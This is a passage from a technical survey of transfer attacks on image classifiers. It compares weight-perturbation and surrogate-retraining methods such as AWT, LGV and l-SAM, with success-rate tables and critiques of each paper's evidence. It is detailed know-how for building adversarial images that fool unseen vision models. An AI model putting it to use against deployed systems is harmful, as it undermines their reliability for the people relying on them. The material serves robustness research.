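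The penalty does not make the four-pixel attack transfer, because a round ball, like isotropic noise, carries no information about which weight the target lacks. For logistic regression, the worst-case weights for an attack image $x'$ are $w + \rho x'/\|x'\|_2$, so the attacker minimises $w \cdot x' + \rho\|x'\|_2$. For any $\rho$ up to 4, half the length of the surrogate's weight vector, the best image is the one that I-FGSM had already found. With a larger ball, the attack lowers the fourth pixel less, but eventually it changes the other pixels less too. The target's score reaches zero at a radius of exactly 8 and is positive at every other radius.

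### SAM and adversarial weight perturbation go uphill first

Readers who know the norm-ball step from training will expect the opposite sign. SAM solves

$$\min_{w} \ \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L_{train}(w + v)$$

and its inner step is $+\rho g / \|g\|_2$. Each update in Foret and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the weight gradient of the loss on a batch of training images.
2. Move the weights uphill by a distance $\rho$.
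3. Compute the gradient again at the new weights.
4. Go back to the starting weights and step downhill using the second gradient.

They found that $\rho = 0.05$ was a solid default and that the 2-norm was typically the best choice. Each update computes gradients twice, so they gave ordinary training twice as many epochs in their comparisons. The algorithm treats $v$ as a constant in the final step, although $v$ depends on $w$. Including the second-order terms this omits made performance worse in an initial experiment, a result they describe as surprising and leave for future work.

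*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) applies the same idea to adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Such networks overfit badly. After 200 epochs, one ResNet-18 variant resisted attacks on 84% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% of the test images. The method, AWP, crafts adversarial examples for each batch, moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on them, computes the training gradient at the perturbed weights, and subtracts the weight perturbation after the update. One weight-perturbation step per batch was enough.

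AWP limits the perturbation $v_l$ of layer $l$'s weights $w_l$ to $\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\|$, so a layer with larger weights may move further. Because the limits scale with the weights, Dinh and colleagues' objection about layer rescaling does not apply to this ball, though it does apply to a ball with a single radius for the whole network, as in SAM or the formula at the start of this section.

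| Method | Inner weight step | Outer step | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Raises the training loss | Weights lower it | The new weights |
| AWP | Raises the loss on adversarial examples | Weights lower it | The new weights |
| Worst-case attack | Lowers the loss on the adversarial example | Image raises it | The image |

In each row, the inner step moves the weights in the direction that is worst for the outer step's goal. A defender wants weights with a low loss, so the inner step moves to nearby weights where the loss is high. SAM therefore makes the network temporarily worse at its task. The inner step lowers the loss when an attacker is trying to find an image that raises it. This makes the surrogate better at recognising that one adversarial image, as a small training step on it would, and the outer step then has to change the image to fool the improved surrogate.

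An attacker who copied SAM's sign would maximize $L + \rho\|\nabla_w L\|_2$, which favors images whose loss depends strongly on the exact weights. This is the overfitting the attacker wants to avoid. SAM's sign suits an attacker who retrains the surrogate beforehand, because retraining optimizes the surrogate's weights rather than an image.

Another difference is that AWP chooses one $v$ for a whole batch, while an attack can choose a separate $v$ for each image. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* counts the shared $v$ as an advantage over perturbing images, because the weights affect the loss on all examples at once. A separate $v$ tests each image more harshly, since it only has to be the worst perturbation for that image, but the attacker can't reuse one modified surrogate across images.

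Even in AWP's own setting, a flatter weight-space surface did not always mean higher test robustness. Across several methods of adversarial training, flatter surfaces went with smaller gaps between training and test robustness. But stopping training early gave the flattest surface without the highest test robustness, because the network had only reached about 60% robustness on its training images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight perturbations somewhat improved the best robustness, while large ones reduced it significantly. It attributes the reduction to the network using some of its capacity to defend against the weight perturbation. That explanation may not carry over to transfer attacks, because an attacker does not train a network to resist $v$, but the size of the perturbation still needs tuning.

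### Adversarial Weight Tuning

The attack called Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) combines both signs. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, adjust the surrogate's weights while the attack runs, using no data except the image under attack. At round $t$ the weights have their own loss:

$$L_{AWT}(w) = L(x'_t, y; w) + L(x, y; w)$$

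The objective adds the loss on the current adversarial image $x'_t$ to the loss on the clean image $x$. Lowering the first term makes the surrogate more resistant to the attack, and lowering the second keeps it accurate on the clean image.

Chen and colleagues choose the first term because they want to flatten the input-space surface. To first order, the loss at $x'_t$ is the loss at the previous image plus the slope along the last step:

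$$L(x'_t, y; w) \approx L(x'_{t-1}, y; w) + (x'_t - x'_{t-1})^\top \nabla_x L(x'_{t-1}, y; w)$$

If the sum falls, the slope may have fallen, or the loss at $x'_{t-1}$ may have fallen with the slope unchanged. The objective does not favour either outcome.

#### The algorithm line by line

The attack saves a copy of the weights and starts with the clean image, $x'_0 = x$. Each of its ten rounds then goes as follows:

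1. **Ascent on the weights.** Compute the gradient of $L_{AWT}$ and move uphill, $\hat{w} = w + \beta \nabla_w L_{AWT}(w)$.
2. **Descent on the weights.** Compute the gradient again at $\hat{w}$ and use it to move the original weights downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L_{AWT}(\hat{w})$.
3. **Sampling around the image.** Draw 20 noisy copies of $x'_t$. For each copy, compute the image gradient, take a small step against it, and compute the gradient at that point too.
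4. **Averaging.** Average each pair of gradients with equal weight, and then average over the 20 copies.
5. **The image step.** Add the normalised average to a running sum, as in MI-FGSM, move every pixel by the sign of the sum, and project back into the $\epsilon$-ball.

After the last round, the attack restores the saved weights and returns the image.

The two weight steps together form a SAM update on a training set of two images. In the first round, both images are the clean input, so the update uses that input alone. The ascent step only determines where the gradient for the descent step is measured. Together, the two steps normally lower the surrogate's loss on the adversarial image, as the max-min problem requires.

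AWT solves that problem only approximately, because its weight changes accumulate from round to round. A worst-case attack would start each round from the pretrained weights and search the ball around them. By the end of AWT, the surrogate has had ten small training steps, nine of them against successive versions of the attack.

#### A norm ball in the formula but not in the algorithm

Chen and colleagues state the weight problem as

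$$\min_{w} \ \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L_{AWT}(w + v)$$

which promises an ascent step of length at most $\rho$. The algorithm they print has no $\rho$. It multiplies the raw gradient by $\beta = 0.005$, without dividing by the gradient's length and without projecting the result into a ball. The descent step, with $\eta = 0.002$, has no bound either.

With a gradient of $(3, 4)$, the ascent step is $(0.015, 0.02)$, which has length 0.025. A gradient ten times as large gives a step of length 0.25, and one a tenth as large gives 0.0025. A normalised step with $\rho = 0.05$ would have length 0.05 in all three cases. The printed attack therefore barely changes the surrogate's weights while the surrogate still classifies both images confidently, and changes them more once the adversarial image produces large gradients.

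That schedule may well be sensible, and it avoids moving the weights the full radius in a meaningless direction. But we cannot tell from AWT's settings how large a norm ball helps transfer. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the ascent. The result tables contain no run with $\beta = 0$, in which the surrogate would take ordinary gradient steps on the same two images, so the gains could come from those steps alone.

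#### Success rates

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and averaged the results over ten random runs. Of the eight methods they compared with AWT, the strongest were PGN and NCS, which search for flat regions of input space and leave the weights fixed. PGN is the most useful comparison because AWT averages image gradients in essentially the same way and with the same settings, so the difference in their results is roughly the effect of tuning the weights.

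The averages below are calculated from their results for individual targets. The nine transformer-based targets include ViT, Swin and DeiT models, and the four convolutional targets are Inception v3, Inception v4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

| Surrogate | Targets | MI-FGSM | NCS | PGN | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 transformer-based | 15.2% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 9 transformer-based | 22.0% | 61.2% | 64.9% | 69.5% |
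| Inception v3 | 9 transformer-based | 16.2% | 41.3% | 34.2% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 convolutional | 34.8% | 71.7% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 4 convolutional | 43.3% | 76.5% | 82.8% | 84.2% |

AWT's gain over PGN varies a lot between model pairs. From a ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, AWT succeeded 59.0% of the time and PGN 49.2%. From a ResNet-101 to Inception v4, the rates were 82.4% and 82.1%. This 0.3-point gap means little, because it is about as large as the variation between runs, and AWT's figures in an appendix differ from those in the main results by up to one point, while the other methods' figures are the same in both places.

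In the abstract, Chen and colleagues claim average gains of nearly 5% on convolutional targets and nearly 10% on transformers. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, AWT beat PGN by 4.1 points on the convolutional targets and 8.8 on the transformers, which roughly fits the claim. With a ResNet-101, the gains were only 1.4 and 4.6 points. The convolutional targets left less room for improvement, but PGN still failed on about a third of the attempts against transformers, so a lack of room does not explain the smaller gain there. With Inception v3, AWT stayed well ahead of PGN but led NCS by less than a point on the transformers, and NCS beat it on DeiT-B, 37.4% to 37.1%.

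#### Weight tuning without the averaged gradients

A further experiment drops the sampling around the image and adds only the weight tuning to four attacks that transform the input. DIM resizes and pads the image at random, TIM aims for perturbations that survive shifts of the image, SIM averages gradients over copies with scaled pixel values, and Admix mixes in small amounts of other images. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and these are averages over nine targets, five of them convolutional:

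| Attack | Alone | With weight tuning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 39.2% | 44.0% | 4.8 |
| TIM | 28.3% | 34.7% | 6.4 |
| Admix | 45.2% | 54.4% | 9.2 |
| SIM | 35.3% | 51.1% | 15.8 |

Tuning raised the success rate in all 36 combinations of attack and target. This is better evidence that moving the weights helps than AWT's overall scores are, because tuning improved four different attacks, none of which uses PGN's sampling. (The paper's text and table give different numbers for Inception v3; the averages here use the table.)

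It also shows that much of AWT's strength comes from PGN's changes to the image gradient rather than from weight tuning. On ViT-B/16, the best of the four combinations, Admix with weight tuning, reached 32.6%, while PGN with fixed weights reached 49.2%. AWT scored 47.3 points higher than MI-FGSM on that target, and PGN's changes account for 37.5 of those points.

Chen and colleagues note that the method requires two extra backward passes per round and different weights for different images. The extra passes add little computation to the 40 image gradients that the sampling already requires in each round, but they add a lot to DIM, which needs only one gradient per round.

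#### A transferability score

Chen and colleagues also propose a way of predicting transfer without a target. Their score for an attack measures how much the surrogate's outputs on the adversarial images change under random weight noise $v$:

$$T = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|f_{w+v}(x^{adv}) - f_w(x^{adv})\|_2 \,\big]$$

Here $f$ stands for the network's outputs rather than its predicted label. A lower score should mean better transfer. They estimate the average from ten noise draws.

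To test it, they made 100 adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM and measured how much each one changed VGG-16's raw score for the true class. Images whose outputs were more stable on the surrogate tended to affect VGG-16 more. The correlation with $T$ was $-0.64$, which accounts for about 41% of the variation between images. The test used one attack and one pair of networks, and it measured changes in a score rather than misclassifications.

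The score is much worse at comparing attacks, which is what an attacker would want it for. It correctly gave AWT the lowest value in all six settings. But with a ResNet-50 and the smallest noise, MI-FGSM scored 0.193 and PGN 0.224, which ranks MI-FGSM as more transferable even though PGN's success rate on the transformers was more than three times as high. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to too few noise draws and caution that the score relies on the target being similar to the surrogate.

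A more basic problem is that the true label does not appear in $T$, so an image that fools no model can still score very well if the surrogate's outputs on it are stable. Stability is useful only when the loss is also high, which is why the max-min objective uses the loss itself. The amount of noise in the correlation test is also questionable. Its amplitude was 0.05, which, if that is a standard deviation, is ten times what Gubri and colleagues used, and noise that large probably damages the surrogate badly.

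### Penalising the sensitivity of the logits

An attack can also discourage dependence on exact weights without moving them. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind the Bayesian attack) does this with a method called CORTA. The aim is still an image that works across a whole neighbourhood of plausible targets, but CORTA replaces the search for the worst weights with a penalty on how sensitive the surrogate's logits are to its weights. Logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities.

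Let $z_k$ be the logit for class $k$ and $a_k = \nabla_w z_k$ its gradient with respect to the weights. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian matrix $A$. When the weights move by $v$, logit $k$ changes by about $a_k^\top v$. Cauchy–Schwarz limits each change to $\|a_k\|_2\|v\|_2$, and squaring and adding over all classes gives

$$\|\Delta z\|_2^2 \approx \sum_k (a_k^\top v)^2 \ \le\ \rho^2 \sum_k \|a_k\|_2^2 = \rho^2 \|A\|_F^2$$

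The last term contains the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix. To first order, then, no perturbation in the ball can shift the logits by more than $\rho\|A\|_F$, and changing the image to reduce $\|A\|_F$ lowers that limit.

The limit can be loose, because a single $v$ usually cannot be parallel to every row. Suppose two classes have gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$, and $\rho = 0.05$. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{50}$, so the limit is 0.35, but the worst shift is only 0.25 because the rows are at right angles. If the second gradient were $(6, 8)$, the rows would point the same way and the limit of 0.56 would be exact. The limit can exceed the true worst shift by a factor of up to the square root of the number of classes, which is 10 on CIFAR-100 and about 32 on ImageNet.

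If every weight instead receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared shift of the logits is $\sigma^2\|A\|_F^2$, to first order. The Frobenius penalty therefore measures the average effect of random noise exactly to that order, but only loosely bounds the effect of the worst perturbation. It is closely related to the score $T$, which measures the average size of such shifts, but CORTA penalizes sensitivity within an attack that also has to fool the surrogate.

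Penalizing the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $A$ also differs from the penalty $\rho\|\nabla_w L\|_2$ that the worst-case step produces. The loss gradient combines the rows of $A$ in proportion to the errors in the predicted probabilities, so it reflects only logit shifts that change the probability of the true class. The Frobenius norm counts shifts in every logit equally. It therefore also penalizes instability that matters little to an untargeted attack, such as whether a slightly different network would call a dog a wolf or a fox. But the loss gradient can be close to zero on an image that the surrogate still classifies correctly with confidence, and there the Jacobian can still guide the attack.

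The second part of CORTA changes the surrogate's activations (the values inside the network) rather than its weights. Because different networks also represent the same image differently in their internal layers, the attack randomly blends the adversarial image's activations with those of the clean image and averages over several blends. The perturbation must then fool the surrogate even when blending removes some of its effect on the internal features.

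Li and colleagues tested CORTA on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, against convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the abstract, they claim that CORTA, using a single surrogate, raises transfer success by 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier method. According to their project page, this gain is for one pair of networks, from a ResNet-18 to the transformer Swin-B on CIFAR-100, so it is weak evidence of the average gain. It also comes from both parts of CORTA together, so we can't tell from it how much the weight penalty contributes.

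The theoretical analysis gives a lower bound connecting the two approximations to the original objective. Such a bound can guarantee how the attack performs across the assumed neighbourhood, but it doesn't show whether a Swin-B belongs in any neighbourhood of a ResNet-18. Only the experiments provide evidence about that.

### Tuning the weights to find a better starting point

Attacks normally start from the clean image, or from a random point near it. In *BMAT*, short for Bilevel-Minimax Adversarial Transfer, the attacker learns a starting perturbation while also changing the surrogate's weights. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, write the inner problem in a form equivalent to

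$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ \min_{w} \ L(x', y; w) + \tau L(x, y; w)$$

With $\tau = 1$, BMAT updates the weights to minimise the same two-image loss as AWT. This again works against the attacker, since it makes the surrogate more resistant to the adversarial image, which is in turn updated to fool the surrogate. BMAT has no ascent step on the weights, and its formulas specify no norm ball. It takes a few plain gradient steps on the weights and restores the pretrained values for each new batch, which limits how far the weights can drift.

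BMAT's weight steps add little computation because one backward pass gives the gradients for both the image and the weights, and BMAT updates both at once. AWT needs separate passes because it has to move the weights to $\hat{w}$ before it can descend.

An outer loop then adjusts the starting perturbation. It runs the short inner attack from the current start, checks how well the resulting image fools a second network, the pseudo-surrogate, and estimates how changing the start would affect that success. Differentiating through every inner step would take too much memory, so Liu and colleagues instead solve a linear system that involves the Hessian with respect to the image perturbation, without writing out the matrix. An ordinary iterative attack then begins from the adjusted start.

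Liu and colleagues report a gain of 26.2% in attack success on ImageNet, across ten targets and 16 base attacks, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene, BMAT reduced the usual accuracy measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions, by 46.4% on the ADE20K data set and 43.7% on Cityscapes.

These figures are weak evidence for weight perturbation in particular, because they measure the combined effect of the learned start, the weight steps and the pseudo-surrogate. Liu and colleagues describe the pseudo-surrogate as the attacker's existing surrogate, reused, or a Bayesian version of it, but in the ImageNet experiments they used an Inception v3. This gave the attacker two architectures to learn from, the other being a ResNet-50, while many of the base attacks in the comparison had only one.

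## Retraining the surrogate into a flatter region

The attacks described so far perturb an already trained surrogate. An attacker who has the training data can instead train the surrogate further, once, before attacking any image, and then run an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM on the result. Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV) works this way. Its proponents link its success to flatness in weight space, but their experiments show that flatness is only part of the explanation.

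### How LGV works

Gubri and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a little downhill after each batch of training images. The learning rate sets the size of these moves. Ordinary training lowers it in stages so that the weights settle into a minimum. LGV raises it again:

1. Load the trained weights $w_0$ and fix the learning rate at 0.05, half the rate at which the original training began.
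2. Train for ten more epochs (passes through the training data), saving a copy of the weights four times per epoch. This gives 40 networks.
3. Shuffle the 40 networks.
4. Run I-FGSM, computing the gradient for each step on the next network in the list and returning to the top when the list runs out.

Each attack step needs one gradient, as with a single surrogate. Five epochs of extra training give nearly the same results on most targets.

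The high learning rate pushes the network out of its original minimum. Its training loss jumped from 0.95 to 3.1 in the first few epochs, and the 40 networks together classified only 70.83% of test images correctly, 5.3 percentage points below the original. Transfer improved reliably for any rate between 0.01 and 0.1. With a rate of 1, training became chaotic, and the success rate on a separately trained ResNet-50 fell from 95% to 9%. Rates below 0.005 lost much of the benefit. Gubri and colleagues suspect that the saved networks then stay too close to the original.

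### Averaging the saved networks

An attacker who is short of memory can merge the $K = 40$ networks into one by averaging them weight by weight:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k$$

This is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a 2018 training technique that averages the weights SGD passes through and tends to find flatter networks that generalise better. For example, if the loss along one weight is $50a^2$ and SGD's large steps keep moving it between $a = 0.1$ and $a = -0.1$, the loss is 0.5 at both points but zero at their average. Gubri and colleagues call the averaged network LGV-SWA.

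To first order, attacking the average is the same as attacking all 40 networks at once. With $J$ again for the matrix of mixed second derivatives, the mean of their image gradients is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \nabla_x L(x, y; w_k) \approx \nabla_x L(x, y; \bar{w}) + J \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} (w_k - \bar{w})$$

and the last term vanishes because the deviations from an average sum to zero.

The table compares these surrogates in the same experiment as the random-noise attack. The third column shows results for the averaged network with added Gaussian noise that is redrawn at each step.

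| Target | Original network | LGV-SWA | LGV-SWA with noise | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 84.9% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6% | 63.9% | 71.7% | 85.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8% | 62.1% | 69.9% | 83.7% |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5% | 61.1% | 69.1% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 44.2% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 42.4% | 47.4% | 67.8% |
| Inception v1 | 10.4% | 31.5% | 34.9% | 58.1% |
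| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 25.3% |

On average over the eight targets, LGV gains 47.8 points over the original network. Replacing the original network with the average of the saved networks gains 27.2 points, and adding noise to that average gains another 5.5. The remaining 15.1 come from using the saved networks themselves instead of noisy copies of their average, so the average is a weaker substitute for them than the first-order argument suggests.

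On all eight targets, LGV also beat every combination of four earlier techniques: momentum, Ghost Networks, random resizing, and a method that favours gradients flowing through skip connections. The margin was small on Inception v3, where the best combination reached 23.6%. Adding momentum and random resizing to LGV raised its rate there to 45.4%. Adding Ghost Networks slightly lowered LGV's rate on every target, which fits the suspicion that Ghost Networks is a crude way of sampling nearby weights.

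### Flat networks that transfer badly

To compare flatness, Gubri and colleagues moved each network's weights in random directions and recorded the loss on ordinary images. Over a distance of 100, the loss rose by 6.67 for the original network, 1.12 for a typical saved network and 0.40 for the network with averaged weights. Their Hessian measurements gave the same ranking.

The original network was generally a better surrogate than any single saved network, so flatness alone is not enough. The saved networks help only when they are averaged or used in turn.

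The averaged surrogate, LGV-SWA, did not always transfer best either. Gubri and colleagues tried surrogates on the straight line between LGV-SWA and the original network. For the ResNet-like targets, the best one lay between 15% and 54% of the way back to the original. They see no contradiction with their account, because the loss looks flat along that stretch too, but flatness does not identify which point on the line will transfer best.

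### The directions in which the saved networks differ

LGV and the noisy version of LGV-SWA sample networks around the same centre, so the flatness of that centre cannot explain the 15.1 points between them. The size of the noise is an unlikely explanation as well, because Gubri and colleagues tuned it on separate images. What differs is the directions. Gaussian noise moves the weights in all 25.6 million dimensions, while the 40 deviations sum to zero and so span at most 39:

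$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\, \bar{w} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k (w_k - \bar{w}) \,\Big\}$$

Gubri and colleagues first tested whether the attack needs the particular networks that SGD visited. They drew the coefficients $z_k$ at random to produce other networks in the same subspace. Success rates were on average only 1.45 points below LGV's, and slightly above them on ResNet-50, so the property that helps the attack belongs to the whole subspace.

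#### Keeping only some of the directions

Principal component analysis replaces the 40 deviations with perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the saved weights vary along them. Gubri and colleagues projected each saved network's deviation onto the first $C$ directions, added the average back, and attacked the resulting networks. With $C = 0$, every network equals LGV-SWA, and with all directions included, the networks are the original LGV set.

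Attack success rose with $C$, but how much each direction contributed depended on the target. Against another ResNet-50, each direction contributed almost in proportion to its variance. Against Inception v3, all the directions contributed about equally, including those in which the weights had barely moved. DenseNet-201 and VGG-19 fell in between. The directions in which SGD moves a network furthest are thus the most useful for attacking networks with the same architecture, but this advantage shrinks or disappears against other architectures.

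#### Moving the deviations to another network

In the last experiment, Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and added the deviations found there to the first network. The results for three targets, which come from a rerun and so differ slightly from those above, are:

| Centre | What is added | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV-SWA | Random noise | 90.4% | 50.0% | 34.9% |
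| LGV-SWA | Another network's deviations | 94.3% | 62.2% | 45.4% |
| LGV-SWA | Its own deviations | 95.4% | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| Original network | Random noise | 60.8% | 23.1% | 14.1% |
| Original network | Another network's deviations, halved | 73.3% | 32.6% | 18.4% |

It is surprising that borrowed deviations work at all, because the order of channels within a layer is arbitrary and a given weight in one network usually has no counterpart at the same position in another. Gubri and colleagues conclude that the subspace has generic properties related to transfer, but do not say what they are. One candidate is the relative size of the movement in each layer, which would carry over to another network. Their random noise had the same standard deviation for every weight, so they did not test whether noise scaled to match LGV's movement in each layer would work as well as the borrowed deviations.

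A flatter centre lets the attacker move the weights further before the networks stop working, although the choice of direction still makes a large difference. The deviations had to be halved for the original network, and at full size they lowered its success rate by 32.8 points on average. The best random noise for the original network was also half as large as the best noise for LGV-SWA (0.005 compared with 0.01).

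### Stopping the training early

Adversarial examples made on LGV's averaged network transfer much better than those made on an ordinary one, which raises the question of how good a single surrogate can become. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) started from the known but odd finding that examples transfer better if the attacker stops training the surrogate early.

They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and used the network from each epoch as the surrogate to attack ten target models. For each target, the success rate peaked between epochs 51 and 55. The average fell from 67.7% at epoch 54 to 56.6% at the end of training, even though the surrogate became more accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, success also peaked soon after a cut in the learning rate, except against two vision transformers, where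 it levelled off at a low rate.

The learning-rate cut mattered more than the epoch. Gubri and colleagues trained five more surrogates, each with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer success peaked just after each cut, though the peak was weaker for the cut at epoch 25. When they never cut the rate, success levelled off without a peak.

They picture the loss surface as a valley. At a high learning rate, SGD jumps from one wall to the other. After the learning rate is cut, SGD descends to the valley floor, where the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer best, and then gradually sinks into deep, narrow holes specific to that network. As evidence, they found that SGD's steps overshot the lowest point in their direction more in the five epochs before each cut than in the five after it. The curvature of the weight-space loss also fell sharply at the cuts. But cutting the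 learning rate changes many things about training at once, so the timing does not establish that lower curvature improved transfer.

The same picture would explain why LGV's saved networks are weak on their own. Training at a constant high learning rate leaves each one on the walls of the loss basin, and averaging them gives a network closer to the floor.

#### Testing the rival explanation

Earlier researchers had explained the benefit of early stopping by the order in which a network learns features. Robust features are image patterns that remain useful for classification under small adversarial perturbations, while non-robust features are useful patterns that such perturbations can destroy. If networks mainly learned robust features first, stopping early would give a surrogate that relied on these more stable and more widely shared features.

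Gubri and colleagues tested this with altered versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had built in 2019, one containing mostly robust features and another mostly non-robust ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on each and used these surrogates to attack ordinary networks throughout training. If the rival explanation were right, transfer from the robust surrogate would fall as training continued, and transfer from the non-robust one would rise. Instead, both peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, as with the original data.

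They also reversed the test, using a surrogate trained on the original images to attack one network trained on robust features and three trained on non-robust ones. If the surrogate had been moving towards non-robust features during training, it should have become better at attacking those three, but the same early epoch was best against all four networks.

These results are strong evidence against a simple trade-off between the two kinds of feature. Gubri and colleagues inferred what a network had learned from how well attacks transferred to and from it, which is less direct than inspecting its features. The results also do not favour flatness over other explanations that do not involve robust features.

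### SAM with an unusually large radius

If sharp holes are the problem, training that avoids them should produce a better surrogate. Gubri and colleagues therefore trained surrogates with SAM. With its standard radius of 0.05 for the worst-case step, SAM raised the average success rate from 56.6% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, the rate rose from 13.3% to 18.7%. On both datasets, SAM did better than early stopping and better than SWA over the last quarter of training.

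A much larger radius worked better still. Gubri and colleagues tuned it on CIFAR-10, using separate images, surrogates and targets so that the test targets could not influence the choice. The main text gives the radius as 0.3 and the appendix as 0.4, six or eight times the standard value. They call the method l-SAM, for SAM with a large neighbourhood.

The next table gives average attack success rates on ten target models, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and an input perturbation budget of 4/255. Training compute is measured in forward and backward passes, relative to ordinary training.

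| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost, ImageNet | Cost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.8% | 60.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4 | 8 |
| l-LookSAM | 34.9% | 77.5% | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| l-SAM | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2 | 2 |
| l-AGSAM | 53.1% | 85.7% | 2 | 2 |

Of the two variants, l-LookSAM recomputes SAM's worst-case step only once every five training steps. l-AGSAM scales the neighbourhood to the size of the weights, as AWP does with its per-layer limits, so its radius of 4 is not comparable with l-SAM's. It also removes part of the gradient that SAM would use.

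Better accuracy cannot explain these gains, because l-SAM lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5% on ImageNet and left accuracy almost unchanged on CIFAR-10. Strong regularisation does not always help, either. Gubri and colleagues found that increasing weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training, did not improve transfer. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates, the best value was the one used to train the targets. This suggests that transfer also depends on how closely the surrogate's training resembles the target's, which the flatness account does not cover.

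The averages also don't show that l-SAM is weak against vision transformers. On ImageNet, its attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time on ViT and 8.2% on Swin, compared with 1.8% and 3.3% for ordinary training. Slight adversarial training, which trains the surrogate on very small adversarial perturbations of its images, reached 17.4% and 16.8%. l-SAM did better on every ResNet-like target, so the two methods have almost the same overall average.

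#### Combining l-SAM with other methods

l-SAM changes only the network, so an attacker can combine it with methods that change the attack. With random resizing, the average ImageNet success rate rose from 47.0% on an ordinary surrogate to 72.5% on l-SAM. Gubri and colleagues tried nine such methods in all, and l-SAM raised the average for every one.

LGV gained the least, from 53.5% to 54.7%. Against ResNet-50, LGV with SAM did worse than LGV alone, at 88.7% rather than 93.3%. The researchers suspect that LGV's extra training conflicts with SAM, because it uses plain SGD and might take the network out of the region SAM had found.

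On the same ten targets, LGV on an ordinary surrogate (53.5%) did better than l-SAM alone (48.8%). Among single networks, l-SAM did better than LGV-SWA, which averaged about 38.7%. LGV-SWA was still far above ordinary SWA (20.8%), presumably because LGV's high learning rate moves the weights beyond the minimum where ordinary training ends. An attacker can therefore get a good result either by training one network carefully or by using many mediocre networks that differ in the right directions.

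### Fine-tuning the surrogate's response to images

Two other methods retrain the surrogate to change its loss in input space. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, fine-tune it so that its gradients point away from images typical of the true class, an approach they call the distribution-relevant attack (DRA). With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, DRA raised the success rate against ViT from 3.8% to 58.5%. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, penalize the slope of the loss with respect to the image, its curvature, or both. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, penalizing both raised the average success rate against five targets from 38.8% to 68.9%.

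Both methods penalise steep input gradients, but they treat curvature differently. LRS penalises it. The DRA objective includes

$$\|\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\|_2^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the surrogate's probability for the correct class. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so lowering the second term raises the trace of the loss's Hessian at the training images. DRA's success is therefore hard to attribute to lower curvature there.

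Wu and colleagues also say that adversarial robustness makes a surrogate's examples transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no such relationship among defended CIFAR-10 networks. The test used ten networks, one drawn at random from each tenth of a robustness ranking of 68. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across attacks. Ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the test did not compare defended networks with undefended ones, which would be closer to what LRS does.

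### What retraining asks of the attacker

Attack-time methods need little more than the trained surrogate. Retraining needs far more data and computation, but the attacker does it only once.

| Method | Training data | Work before the attack | Work during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A tenth of the set | One forward pass over that tenth for each noisy network | One gradient per step |
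| AWT | None | None | Two weight gradients per step, plus 40 image gradients |
| LGV | Whole set | 10 epochs | One gradient per step |
| l-SAM | Whole set | Full training at twice the usual cost | One gradient per step |
| DRA | Whole set | 20 epochs with an added loss | One gradient per step |
| LRS | Whole set | 10 epochs with an added loss | One gradient per step |

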